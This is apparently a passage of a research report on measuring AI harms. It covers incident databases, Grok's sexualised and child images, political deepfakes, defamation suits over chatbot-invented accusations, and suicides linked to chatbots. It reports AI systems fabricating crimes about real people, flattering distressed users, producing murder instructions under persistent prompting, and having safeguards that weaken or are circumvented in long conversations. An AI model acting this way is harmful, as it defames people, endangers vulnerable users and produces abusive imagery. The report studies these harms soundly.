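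Other entries have no victim. According to TechRound, the AI Incident Database includes a case in which an IT professional tested a chatbot called Nomi and, after persistent prompting, got it to produce instructions for murder. The test showed that the chatbot could help a killer, but not that it had done so, and the case looks more like what Paeth and colleagues call an issue. Cybernews included it in a group of 37 cases of unsafe or violent content that also contains the death of a teenager, so that figure is not a count of people harmed.

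### What the database is still good for

Richards and colleagues argue that the AI Incident Database can't be used to map AI harm. Besides the bias of news coverage towards striking events, they note that only a small fraction of the incidents in the news reach the database, and that nearly all of the reports are in English. Atherton's later searches in the Balkans address the language problem, but they also show how much the database's contents depend on where editors look. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings, and suggested that there might be so many because a few editors had submitted many of the reports.

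The number of reports under an incident is a poor guide to public interest. One frequent submitter told researchers that they stopped looking for articles when new ones added nothing or they ran out of time.

The database also falls short of its original purpose. Its founders were inspired by aviation, where investigators examine each crash in detail so that other airlines can avoid the same failure. News reports rarely explain what went wrong inside an AI system, and companies have added very little. Editors had tagged 163 reports in 48 incidents as responses from the responsible parties, but Richards and colleagues found that only five were official statements of the kind the editors wanted.

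The researchers think the data is still useful for studying how people react after a harm. Incidents in which nobody could identify the developer or the organisation using the system made up 9.4% of the database, but 29% of the incidents with tagged responses. Most of these incidents involved deepfakes, and the responses came mainly from victims, parents and lawmakers. The researchers suggest that others acted because there was nobody to hold responsible.

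Their main example is from a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, where fake nude images of female students circulated in 2023. A 14-year-old student said the images showed more than 30 girls. The police investigated but had not recovered any of the images, which made it hard to identify who was responsible. The student and her mother lobbied lawmakers, New Jersey committed to drafting a new law, and two members of Congress reintroduced a federal bill.

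The 29% figure is based on only about 14 incidents, and editors chose which reports to tag, so the general pattern is tentative. The Westfield case is stronger evidence of how this kind of harm unfolds. It shows that fake images can disrupt the lives of dozens of people even when the police can't find any of the files. Preserving such case histories makes a database useful even if its totals are unreliable.

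### Sexual deepfakes of adults

Most of the misuse in the AI Incident Database is fraud. In the Cybernews count for 2025, 179 of the 346 incidents involved fake audio, images or video, and 107 of those were frauds. The other 72 deepfake incidents made up about a fifth of the year's total. Fraud may be easier to report because victims can say exactly how much they lost and have less reason to fear that publicity will spread the fake further.

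Atherton's two roundups list 23 incidents of sexual imagery, harassment or extortion added between February and July 2026, counting those involving adults and children together. They range from a Texas student reportedly posting one fake nude of a classmate to a New Jersey man allegedly publishing hundreds of albums of deepfake pornography.

The estimates for Grok are far larger. The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of the images Grok posted on X, or 41%, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated just over 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, but its figure also includes images of men and children.

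The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH took a sample of 20,000 images and used AI to help classify them. It judged 12,995 of them, or 65%, to be sexualised, and applied that share to the 4.6 million images that Grok had made. With a sample that large, chance has almost no effect on the result, so the estimate's accuracy depends mainly on whether the sample was representative and what counted as sexualised.

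Neither total counts victims. One woman could appear in hundreds of images, and some users may have edited pictures of themselves. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photos or the requests, or determine whether anyone had consented. The OECD monitor nevertheless describes all 3 million images as non-consensual. Many surely were, given what users were asking for, but CCDH didn't measure the share.

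Researchers who looked for non-consensual images found far fewer. The detection company Copyleaks estimated about one a minute in the images it observed on December 31, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, and another researcher catalogued almost 500 cases. CCDH's total averages about 190 sexualised images a minute. The two rates don't necessarily conflict, because Copyleaks called its estimate conservative and based it on one day near the start of the surge. The true rate of non-consensual images is probably well above Copyleaks's estimate and below CCDH's rate for sexualised images.

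Outside researchers also depend on X for access. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into sexual images made without consent, and that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok. Studies of public posts also miss images made in private apps. After X restricted the feature on its site, *The Washington Post* found that Grok's separate app would still undress people in photos.

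Counting victims would require surveying people directly, ideally a random sample of the population. Even that would miss anyone who had never discovered the images. The harm also varies widely between victims. A woman whose employer receives a fake video may lose her job, while another may never learn that a stranger made a similar video of her and deleted it.

### AI-made images of child abuse

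CCDH estimated that Grok produced about 23,000 sexualised images of children in the same eleven days, or one every 41 seconds. This figure is much less certain than the total for all sexualised images, because it is based on only 101 images in the sample, each representing about 230 in the estimate. Even if the sample was random and every label was correct, sampling error could put the true figure anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

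Classification errors could matter more. If the software wrongly flagged one in every 400 of the other images as showing a child, and nobody caught the errors, about 50 of the 101 cases would be false. Age is also hard to judge, because a young-looking adult and an older teenager can look much alike, and mistakes could make the estimate too low or too high. CCDH describes the images as "likely" to show children.

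A sexualised image of a child does not always meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, which differs between countries. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts assess such images, applies a stricter standard than CCDH. It reported finding "criminal imagery" of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok. This is better evidence than CCDH's estimate that Grok produced illegal images, but it does not show how many.

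The AI Incident Database doesn't separate AI-generated sexual images of children from deepfakes of adults. At least three of the twelve sexual-imagery entries from May to July 2026 involve school students, and another concerns a Pennsylvania man accused of using Grok to make child abuse images. Incident 1329 covers the thousands of images of children in CCDH's estimate, along with those of adults. Counting entries would therefore give one image on Snapchat the same weight as all the sexual images Grok posted on X.

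According to Holyrood, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly available on X on January 15, a week after the sample period ended. Deleting a post doesn't remove copies that people have already saved. A fraud victim's financial loss is fixed once the money is paid, but an image can do further harm each time someone shares it.

### Deceptive political media

Political fakes are the hardest of the three to count, because people disagree about what one fake is. An entry in the AI Incident Database can cover a single altered photo or a campaign that runs for months across several countries. Paeth and colleagues note that one deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, has its own incident number, as does each of several whole Russian disinformation campaigns. Editors often have little choice but to record a campaign as one incident, since journalists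 may describe it without giving details of each fake.

The 41 political entries that editors added from February to July 2026 cover varied kinds of misuse. In Kosovo, some AI-generated airport videos reportedly showed voters arriving from abroad to support the politician Albin Kurti, and others showed them opposing him. In Bulgaria, a network of allegedly fake Facebook profiles with AI-generated faces promoted one party's posts before an election to make the party look popular, without faking any event.

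Some entries involve little deception. Donald Trump reportedly posted a racist video that showed Barack and Michelle Obama as apes. Few viewers can have taken it for real footage, and the harm was the insult itself.

In other incidents, AI systems made genuine material look false. During the war in Iran, Grok reportedly told users that an authentic video of Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was a deepfake. Grok and Google's Gemini also misidentified a real photo of a graveyard after a strike on a school. A project that counted only synthetic images and videos would miss both cases, although people who can't tell which evidence is genuine may be as badly misled as those who believe a fake.

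Reports of the overall trend also conflict. The OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025) reports that the volume of deepfakes grew by nearly 900%, but that figure covers fakes of every kind, including scams and harassment. TIME used an AI tool to sort incidents by type and found that reports of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. Both could be true if fakes became more common and journalists lost interest in all but the most striking ones. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* found that some themes took a growing share of coverage and others a shrinking or irregular one.

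A more accurate count of fakes would not show their effect. A fake video seen by five million people who already support the candidate it praises might change no votes, while one seen by 2,000 undecided voters in a close local race might change the result. Measuring the effect would require knowing who saw the video, who believed it, and how they would have voted otherwise. Researchers can't check the last of these directly because ballots are secret, so they have to rely on surveys and experiments.

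## False statements about people: defamation by AI systems

An AI system can falsely accuse a person of a crime without anyone wanting it to, whereas a fake nude image is made because somebody asked for it. The parent who asked a chatbot about a local schoolteacher had no grudge, and neither did the people who built the chatbot, but the teacher could still lose their job over the theft conviction it invented. Courts have long dealt with falsehoods that damage a reputation, so much of the public evidence about this kind of harm comes from lawsuits. There are very few of these, and hardly any have led to a decision on who was at fault.

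### How a model comes to make an accusation

A language model produces text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It uses patterns in its training text to calculate which words are likely to come next, then adds one to the answer. *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a guide by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, explains that when a model lacks reliable information, it fills the gap, sometimes with made-up facts and sources.

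Suppose the parent asks what the teacher was convicted of. The model's training text may contain nothing about this teacher, but it contains many court reports in which similar wording usually leads to the name of an offence. "Theft" is therefore a likely next word even if no record links it to the teacher, and the model may add a date and a penalty for the same reason. It doesn't check the answer against court records unless the developer has added a search step.

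Web search can also cause mistakes, because the model may combine pages about different people. An AI summary in Microsoft's Bing search engine described the work of Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, and then, after the word "however", attributed to him the eighteen-year sentence of Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist whose first name is spelled differently.

An AI summary can also overstate its source. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Sergii Grybniak of fraud in a crypto token sale that raised about $600,000. A court found that he had sold unregistered securities but left the fraud claims undecided, and he settled without admitting or denying them. Grybniak is suing Google and X because their AI systems allegedly generated claims that a federal court had held him responsible for fraud. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on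 a law blog, notes that newspapers often face this sort of claim.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

The details vary by state, but a plaintiff in the US generally has to show that the defendant made a false statement of fact about them, that it reached someone else, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement harmed their reputation. The teacher can easily show that the conviction is false and that the answer names them. According to Quinn Emanuel, one reader can be enough if the court treats the company, rather than the user who typed the question, as the speaker. In AI cases, it is harder to show that a reader would take the answer as fact, that the company was at fault, and that the answer did measurable damage.

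Companies might also claim immunity under Section 230, a US law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. Volokh and Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You?*, argue that the law doesn't cover AI-generated content, while Quinn Emanuel calls the question unsettled. Immunity seems hardest to justify when the accusation appears on no web page, because no one else wrote it.

### Would a reader take it as fact?

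In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the group while he was its finance chief. The lawsuit was real, but Walters had no part in it and had never held the job.

Walters sued OpenAI and lost in May 2025, when a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial. The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had displayed warnings to Riehl that it couldn't open the document and that the lawsuit was too recent for its training data. Riehl had a copy of the real complaint, knew that ChatGPT sometimes produced false information, and established within about ninety minutes that the answer was false.

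Few people who ask a chatbot about a neighbour or a job applicant are in that position. The teacher's accuser, for example, would have no court file to compare with the answer. The law also differs in Delaware, where a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the reader believed the statement. Judge Adams (2026) pointed this out in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* when Google relied on the Walters decision.

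AI companies argue that they warn everyone to expect mistakes. One post listed in Reason's *Large Libel Models* counters that a statement can be defamatory even if readers know there is a considerable risk of error. This seems right in practice. An employer who reads that an applicant may have a theft conviction, even alongside a note that AI can make mistakes, can hire someone else rather than take the time to check, and the applicant might never learn why.

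### Fault when nobody wrote the sentence

A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person, like the teacher, usually has to prove only negligence, or a lack of reasonable care. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must show actual malice in the people responsible for the publication. But no employee of OpenAI wrote the answer about Walters or read it before Riehl did.

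Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault for releasing software it knew could invent things. The court disagreed, partly because OpenAI had presented evidence of its efforts to reduce false answers. If Walters had won on this point, developers could have been liable for every damaging falsehood, however careful they had been. Under the court's approach, however, the first victim of a false answer may have no claim against anyone.

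Later plaintiffs have therefore relied on warnings they sent to the company. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had said he took part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. He said he had repeatedly warned Meta about the statement. They settled that August, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI.

Starbuck sued Google two months later over 22 statements that he dates from August 14 to October 17, 2025. They include accusations of rape and a claim that he was convicted of assault. He had written to Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, before any of the 22 statements. Adams had not seen the letters, but she reasoned that they might have described the same falsehoods, and that the people responsible might have read them and done nothing.

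On July 24, 2026, she denied Google's motion to dismiss the case, without deciding whether Google had defamed Starbuck. At this stage a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and considers only whether he could conceivably win, and Google had agreed to assume for the motion that AI output can be defamatory. Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters that Google says Starbuck deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the case as being about Bard, an older Google chatbot, but Google had merged Bard into Gemini more than a year before the first of the 22 statements.

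James Keene's case shows why warning a company about false statements by its AI may not stop them. Keene, an author and former FBI operative, alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He says Google privately apologised after he complained. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), his amended complaint lists different false statements from June to September 2026, including that he was a "successful drug/gun dealer". A federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed in September.

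A model that makes a false accusation can produce a new one about the same person the next day, in different words, whereas a newspaper can retract a sentence and not print it again. The courts will have to decide whether a complaint about one false statement puts a company on notice of later ones. If it doesn't, people like Keene would have to report each version after someone had already read it.

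### Putting a price on a reputation

Walters testified that he had suffered no actual damages, which was another reason he lost. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has much better evidence of damages because customers cancelled contracts. It sued Google in March 2025 over an AI Overview that said the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive practices. No such lawsuit existed, and the company's complaint says none of the linked pages reported one, according to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*.

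Even here the size of the loss is uncertain. Quinn Emanuel puts the documented cancellations at hundreds of thousands of dollars and the damages claimed at between $110 million and $210 million, more than a hundred times as much. In a letter sent with its lawsuit, the company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. Some of the gap could reflect real losses, since customers who read the summary and never called would leave no cancelled contract, but the company would have to persuade a court that such customers existed.

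In January 2026 a federal court sent the case back to state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. The ruling did not address whether the summary was defamatory.

### The Munich ruling

A German court has gone further than any of the American courts. In January 2026, people who searched for the publisher Verlagshaus24 with the German word for "scam" got an AI Overview saying that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. Google's autocomplete suggested that search. The summary had mixed up the publisher and one of its subsidiaries with unrelated companies.

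The Munich regional court ordered Google to stop making eight of the ten statements that Verlagshaus24 had complained about, and each violation could cost Google up to €250,000 (LG München I, 2026). *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) dates the ruling to June 12, but the judgment itself is dated May 28.

The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. It reasoned that an AI Overview organises material from several pages into a new answer, that only Google controls how it does so, and that some of the claims appeared on none of the cited pages. If Google were only passing on other people's content, the publishers would have had nobody to sue for those claims. The judges also rejected the argument that readers could check the links, because many people read only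 the summary, as they would a headline.

Google argued that it should be liable only after learning of an obvious violation. But the publishers had complained on February 2, by letter and then through Google's online form, and a search eight days later still produced a similar summary.

The Munich ruling is a preliminary injunction, not an award of damages, and Google plans to appeal, according to ASIS International. A Frankfurt court had earlier accepted that Google could be liable for a false AI Overview, but found that the overview in that case was not false when read in full. The Munich approach would still help someone like the teacher more than the American cases do, because the teacher could get the statement stopped without proving what anyone at Google knew.

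### Nine lawsuits

The Volokh Conspiracy counted Grybniak's two suits as the eighth and ninth of their kind in US courts as of June 2026. Starbuck also brought two, so the nine came from at most seven plaintiffs or groups of plaintiffs. The table shows how six of the US cases stood in autumn 2026.

| Case | Status | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | OpenAI won in May 2025 | No actual damages, by Walters's own testimony |
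| Battle v. Microsoft | Court ordered arbitration in October 2024 | Any award may stay private |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Settled in August 2025 | Undisclosed |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Back in state court since January 2026 | $110 million to $210 million claimed |
| Starbuck v. Google | Motion to dismiss denied in July 2026 | $15 million claimed |
| Keene v. Google | Part allowed to proceed in September 2026, complaint amended in October | At least $2.5 million or $250 million claimed |

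Keene's complaint gives both figures but doesn't explain the difference. The last column would add up to a large sum, but it would measure only the amounts lawyers requested.

The number of AI defamation suits also depends on which cases are counted. For example, a proposed class action over Grok's sexualised images alleges defamation among other claims, on the theory that the pictures falsely suggest the women posed for them.

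Most people whom an AI system defames will probably never sue. The false statement usually appears on one user's screen, where the person it names doesn't see it, and the next user may get a different answer. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* cites a Times study which found that AI Overviews can give conflicting answers within seconds. Google told the Munich court that the disputed text was no longer available because machine learning had since changed it. The publishers had saved copies, but someone who heard about such an answer a month later might have no evidence to show a judge. A crypto payment, by contrast, stays on the public ledger whether or not the victim notices it.

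Even people who discover that an AI system has made false statements about them may not sue. In 2023 ChatGPT generated a false claim that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. He was actually the whistleblower in the case. His lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the claim, but he never sued, according to 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of foreign disputes. Suing is expensive, and a private person who sues risks spreading the accusation to people who had never heard it. Plaintiffs so far include a radio host, an activist with a large following and an author whose life inspired a television series. Strangers are more likely to ask AI systems about them than about most people, and they are more likely to hear about the answers.

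The only large number in these cases came from a chatbot. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI produced output stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams allowed the claim to stand because the system might have tracked its users and reported the number correctly. The number is still a poor basis for an estimate, because a model can generate a precise figure in the same way that it generates a false claim that someone was convicted of a crime. Starbuck also alleges in his complaint that Google's AI invented its sources.

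### A made-up estimate

An analyst could estimate the hidden total by multiplying the number of answers that AI systems give about named people each day by the share that contain a damaging falsehood, and then by the share of those false answers that reach somebody whose opinion matters, such as an employer, customer or neighbour. Nobody has published reliable figures for these, so all the numbers below are invented.

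| Hypothetical | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about named people per day | 10 million | 50 million | 200 million |
| Share with a damaging falsehood | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Damaging false answers per day | 10 | 500 | 20,000 |
| Share of those seen by someone who matters | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Harmful answers per year | about 37 | about 9,100 | about 1.5 million |

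Both estimates count answers rather than victims. The high estimate is 40,000 times the low one, although no single assumption changes by more than a factor of 100. Nine lawsuits since 2023 would be a substantial share of the problem if the low estimate is right, but they would be almost no help in judging its size if the high one is.

The share of readers whose decisions could affect the accused has to be measured among people who see the false answers, not among everyone who reads AI answers. For example, people who search for a company's name with the word "scam" are often deciding whether to buy from it, and that wording also makes a false accusation more likely.

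Suppose that 1% of the 50 million daily questions are suspicious questions like this one. If 1 in 1,000 of the answers is falsely damaging and half of the people asking matter to the person named, there are 250 harmful answers a day. For the other 99% of questions, suppose that 1 in a million answers is falsely damaging and 1% of the people asking matter to the person named. These add less than one harmful answer a day. Multiplying the number of questions by the overall average of each rate would give about 8 a day, roughly a thirtieth of the correct total.

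### Why a general error rate won't do

A test of accuracy can't supply the missing rate of false accusations, because most errors accuse nobody, such as the wrong year for a singer's first album or the wrong opening hours for a dentist. One analysis found that about 10% of AI Overviews were inaccurate, according to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*. Applied to 50 million answers about people a day, that rate would mean 5 million inaccurate answers. If 1 in 10,000 of those were a damaging accusation, there would be 500 a day, but that fraction is a guess.

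Accuracy tests need questions with known answers, so they favour well-documented people. A teacher, for example, may appear online only in a staff list and a report on the school fair. A model might invent more about someone like that, or it might more often reply that it has no information. The tests could therefore understate or overstate how often models make false statements about little-known people.

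A falling error rate does not guarantee less harm. A post on Reason's list quotes a warning that invented statements can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust the models. If errors halved but readers became three times as likely to act on an answer without checking, the damage from false accusations could rise by half.

Researchers could measure the rate of damaging falsehoods directly. They could recruit volunteers from the general population, ask several AI systems the questions an employer or neighbour might ask about each volunteer, and check every accusation with the volunteer and against the public record. The study would have to be large, because a test of 10,000 answers would probably find no false accusations if the true rate were 1 in 100,000. Researchers would need about 300,000 answers with no false accusations to be 95% confident that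 the rate was below 1 in 100,000. They would also need the companies' records to find out how often people ask such questions and who asks them.

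## Deaths linked to AI: chatbots and automated vehicles

A death, unlike a false accusation, almost always leaves an official record, so people usually dispute its cause rather than whether it happened. A headline that links a death to a chatbot may mean only that the person had used one, or that the person would be alive without it. Deaths involving automated vehicles are easier to study because US regulators require companies to report crashes and the companies know how many miles their cars have driven.

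### Four meanings of "linked to"

Suppose a man who has been depressed for years dies by suicide, and his sister finds months of chatbot conversations on his laptop. She now knows that he used a chatbot, and she may find that it said something harmful, such as agreeing that he was a burden to his family. She may conclude that this contributed to his death, perhaps by deepening his despair or keeping him from calling a friend. She may even believe that he would not have died without the chatbot.

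Each of these claims needs different evidence. The laptop proves that he used the chatbot, and the transcript shows what it said. Neither shows how he would have spent those months without it. He might have called the friend or sat up reading bleak posts on a forum.

A shocking chatbot transcript is weaker evidence of what caused a suicide than it seems, because a person who had already decided to die may have ignored the replies. But a chatbot whose replies are kind and unobjectionable could still contribute to a death if talking to it late every night replaces sleep and time with other people.

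Legal liability also requires more than a harmful reply. Under California's standard jury instructions, the defendant's conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm. It need not be the only cause, but it generally doesn't count if the same harm would have happened anyway. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own independent act, for which others are not liable, though they make exceptions.

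### How a chatbot comes to say something dangerous

Developers train chatbots to answer talk of suicide with sympathy and a crisis line, such as 988, which people in the US can call or text at any hour. This training is less reliable in long conversations. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might give the right hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. A model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so weeks of despairing messages can probably outweigh the effect of its training.

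Chatbots also tend to agree with people. Developers adjust their models partly to give the answers users prefer, and users often prefer to hear that they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the update had made it too flattering. Agreement is more dangerous when users say that they are worthless or that someone is plotting against them.

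Experts told Fortune (2026) that features such as a humanlike manner, long conversations and memory of personal details encourage emotional bonds with chatbots. They thought teenagers might be especially vulnerable because they may not understand a chatbot's limits.

### The Garcia case

Character.AI lets users chat with invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after forming a deep attachment to some of them, according to ABC 17 News. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and its two founders, along with Google and its parent, Alphabet. Moen (2026) describes what followed in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a survey of court records on an app maker's website.

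The defendants argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US, barred all of Garcia's claims. They also argued that the app was not a product, so the law on defective products didn't apply. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

On May 20, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She dismissed Alphabet from the case and rejected a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations.

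Like the ruling in Starbuck's case against Google, this one only let the claims proceed. Conway did not decide whether the app had caused Sewell's death, and nobody will in this case because the parties settled. They told the court of their agreement in January 2026, and Garcia dropped the suit on October 15 and cannot bring it again. The court record doesn't include the terms. Her agreement was one of several with families. Moen found that a California court had approved a "global settlement" with "numerous claimants" in July.

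In a joint statement with the families, Character.AI said it had taken "innovative and decisive steps with regard to AI safety and teens". In late 2025, it had stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

The company entered bankruptcy on October 12, three days before Garcia's case was dismissed. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said the service would close if no suitable buyer appeared. Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license the company's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. On November 4, a court approved bidding rules, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The lawsuits may have contributed to the bankruptcy, which does not establish that the company was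 at fault.

### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls this the first suit of its kind against the company. The parents alleged that ChatGPT systematically isolated Adam from the people who loved him and became his "suicide coach".

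OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its reply to the court that November, it said that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. If Adam was already in danger, it is harder to prove that he would have lived had he not used ChatGPT. But a chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still do harm in another reply, and a bad reply may most affect a teenager who is already in danger.

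Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager. Fortune (2025) reported that four of them had died by suicide. The plaintiffs' lawyers claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", meaning too eager to agree. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

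A San Francisco court now handles many of these cases together. It began with twelve in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits by July, and that plaintiffs' lawyers had told the judge there could soon be 50 or more. The coordinated group stood at 33 on December 1, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). This growth is weak evidence that deaths are rising, because lawsuits can also increase with publicity and lawyers' search for clients, and several of the plaintiffs survived the harm they allege.

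One of the newest cases is that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents the family, says he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause. This account suggests that he would not have died without ChatGPT, because it removes the most obvious other explanations. It is less conclusive than it sounds, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in a 2018 study of 27 US states that 54% of people who died by suicide had no known mental health condition.

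Tech Justice Law filed two other suits the same week, for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works. Both allege that months of conversation with ChatGPT left them with psychosis, and both are recovering.

Some suits concern people who never used the chatbot. The heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, allege that ChatGPT intensified her son's delusions about her before he killed her and himself, according to Fortune (2025). A woman suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In both cases, a court would have to connect the chatbot to the harm through another person's decision to kill.

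Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit with a shorter causal chain. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. Doctors know much more about the effects of stopping such a drug than about how reading bleak philosophy affects a teenager.

### Product or service?

Many of the plaintiffs rely on strict product liability, which makes even a careful manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product. The Raines, for example, argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. If the court agrees, these families would have to rely on other claims, such as negligence. Under either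 rule, they have to connect the defect or the carelessness to the death.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarises the eight October suits, which mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were not. A state could win on that claim by proving that the statements were misleading, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

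Moen found that, as of October 25, 2026, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. The survey covers federal court records and the websites of attorneys general, so it could have missed a state court ruling. But KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (December 1) describes families who are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. The lack of a verdict doesn't show that chatbots are harmless, because the Character.AI families settled and the OpenAI cases are young. In April a federal judge refused to pause a suit over two deaths, but only because the related state cases wouldn't resolve all of its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

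### Counting the cases

No agency counts deaths linked to chatbots or suicides among people who lost their savings to crypto scams. The published tallies of chatbot deaths come from journalists, volunteers and lawyers. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), Hill and Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. A motion reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) discusses eight suits against OpenAI, five of them for wrongful death.

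| Tally | Deaths | What puts a death in the tally |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times investigation, November 2025 | 3 | A mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT |
| Seven suits reported by Fortune, November 2025 | 4 | A suit blaming OpenAI for a user's suicide |
| Eight suits in the motion published by The Volokh Conspiracy, June 2026 | 5 | A claim for wrongful death |

The last two rows overlap. The eight suits are the seven from November plus the Raines' earlier one, so the five deaths include the four in the November suits.

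Wikipedia's *Deaths linked to chatbots* uses a broader criterion and covers more companies. It includes deaths for which someone has cited a chatbot as a direct or contributing factor, so a relative's belief can be enough. None of these lists requires proof that the person would otherwise have lived. They are also far from complete, because a family has to know that the conversations existed, get into the account and decide to speak publicly.

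### What OpenAI disclosed

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people.

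These figures estimate how many ChatGPT users may be in danger, but they don't show whether ChatGPT put them there. For comparison, a US government survey for 2023 estimated that about 3.7 million adults, or 1.4%, had made a suicide plan in the past year. OpenAI warned that these ChatGPT conversations are rare and hard to detect, so small changes in its method could change its estimates considerably.

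In the same post, OpenAI reported that a new version of GPT-5 gave the desired response in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI defined the desired response with the help of clinicians. The test shows that the company can reduce harmful replies, but not how many deaths that prevents. The remaining 9% also can't be applied to the 1.2 million people, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty.

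### Why a list of cases can't settle it

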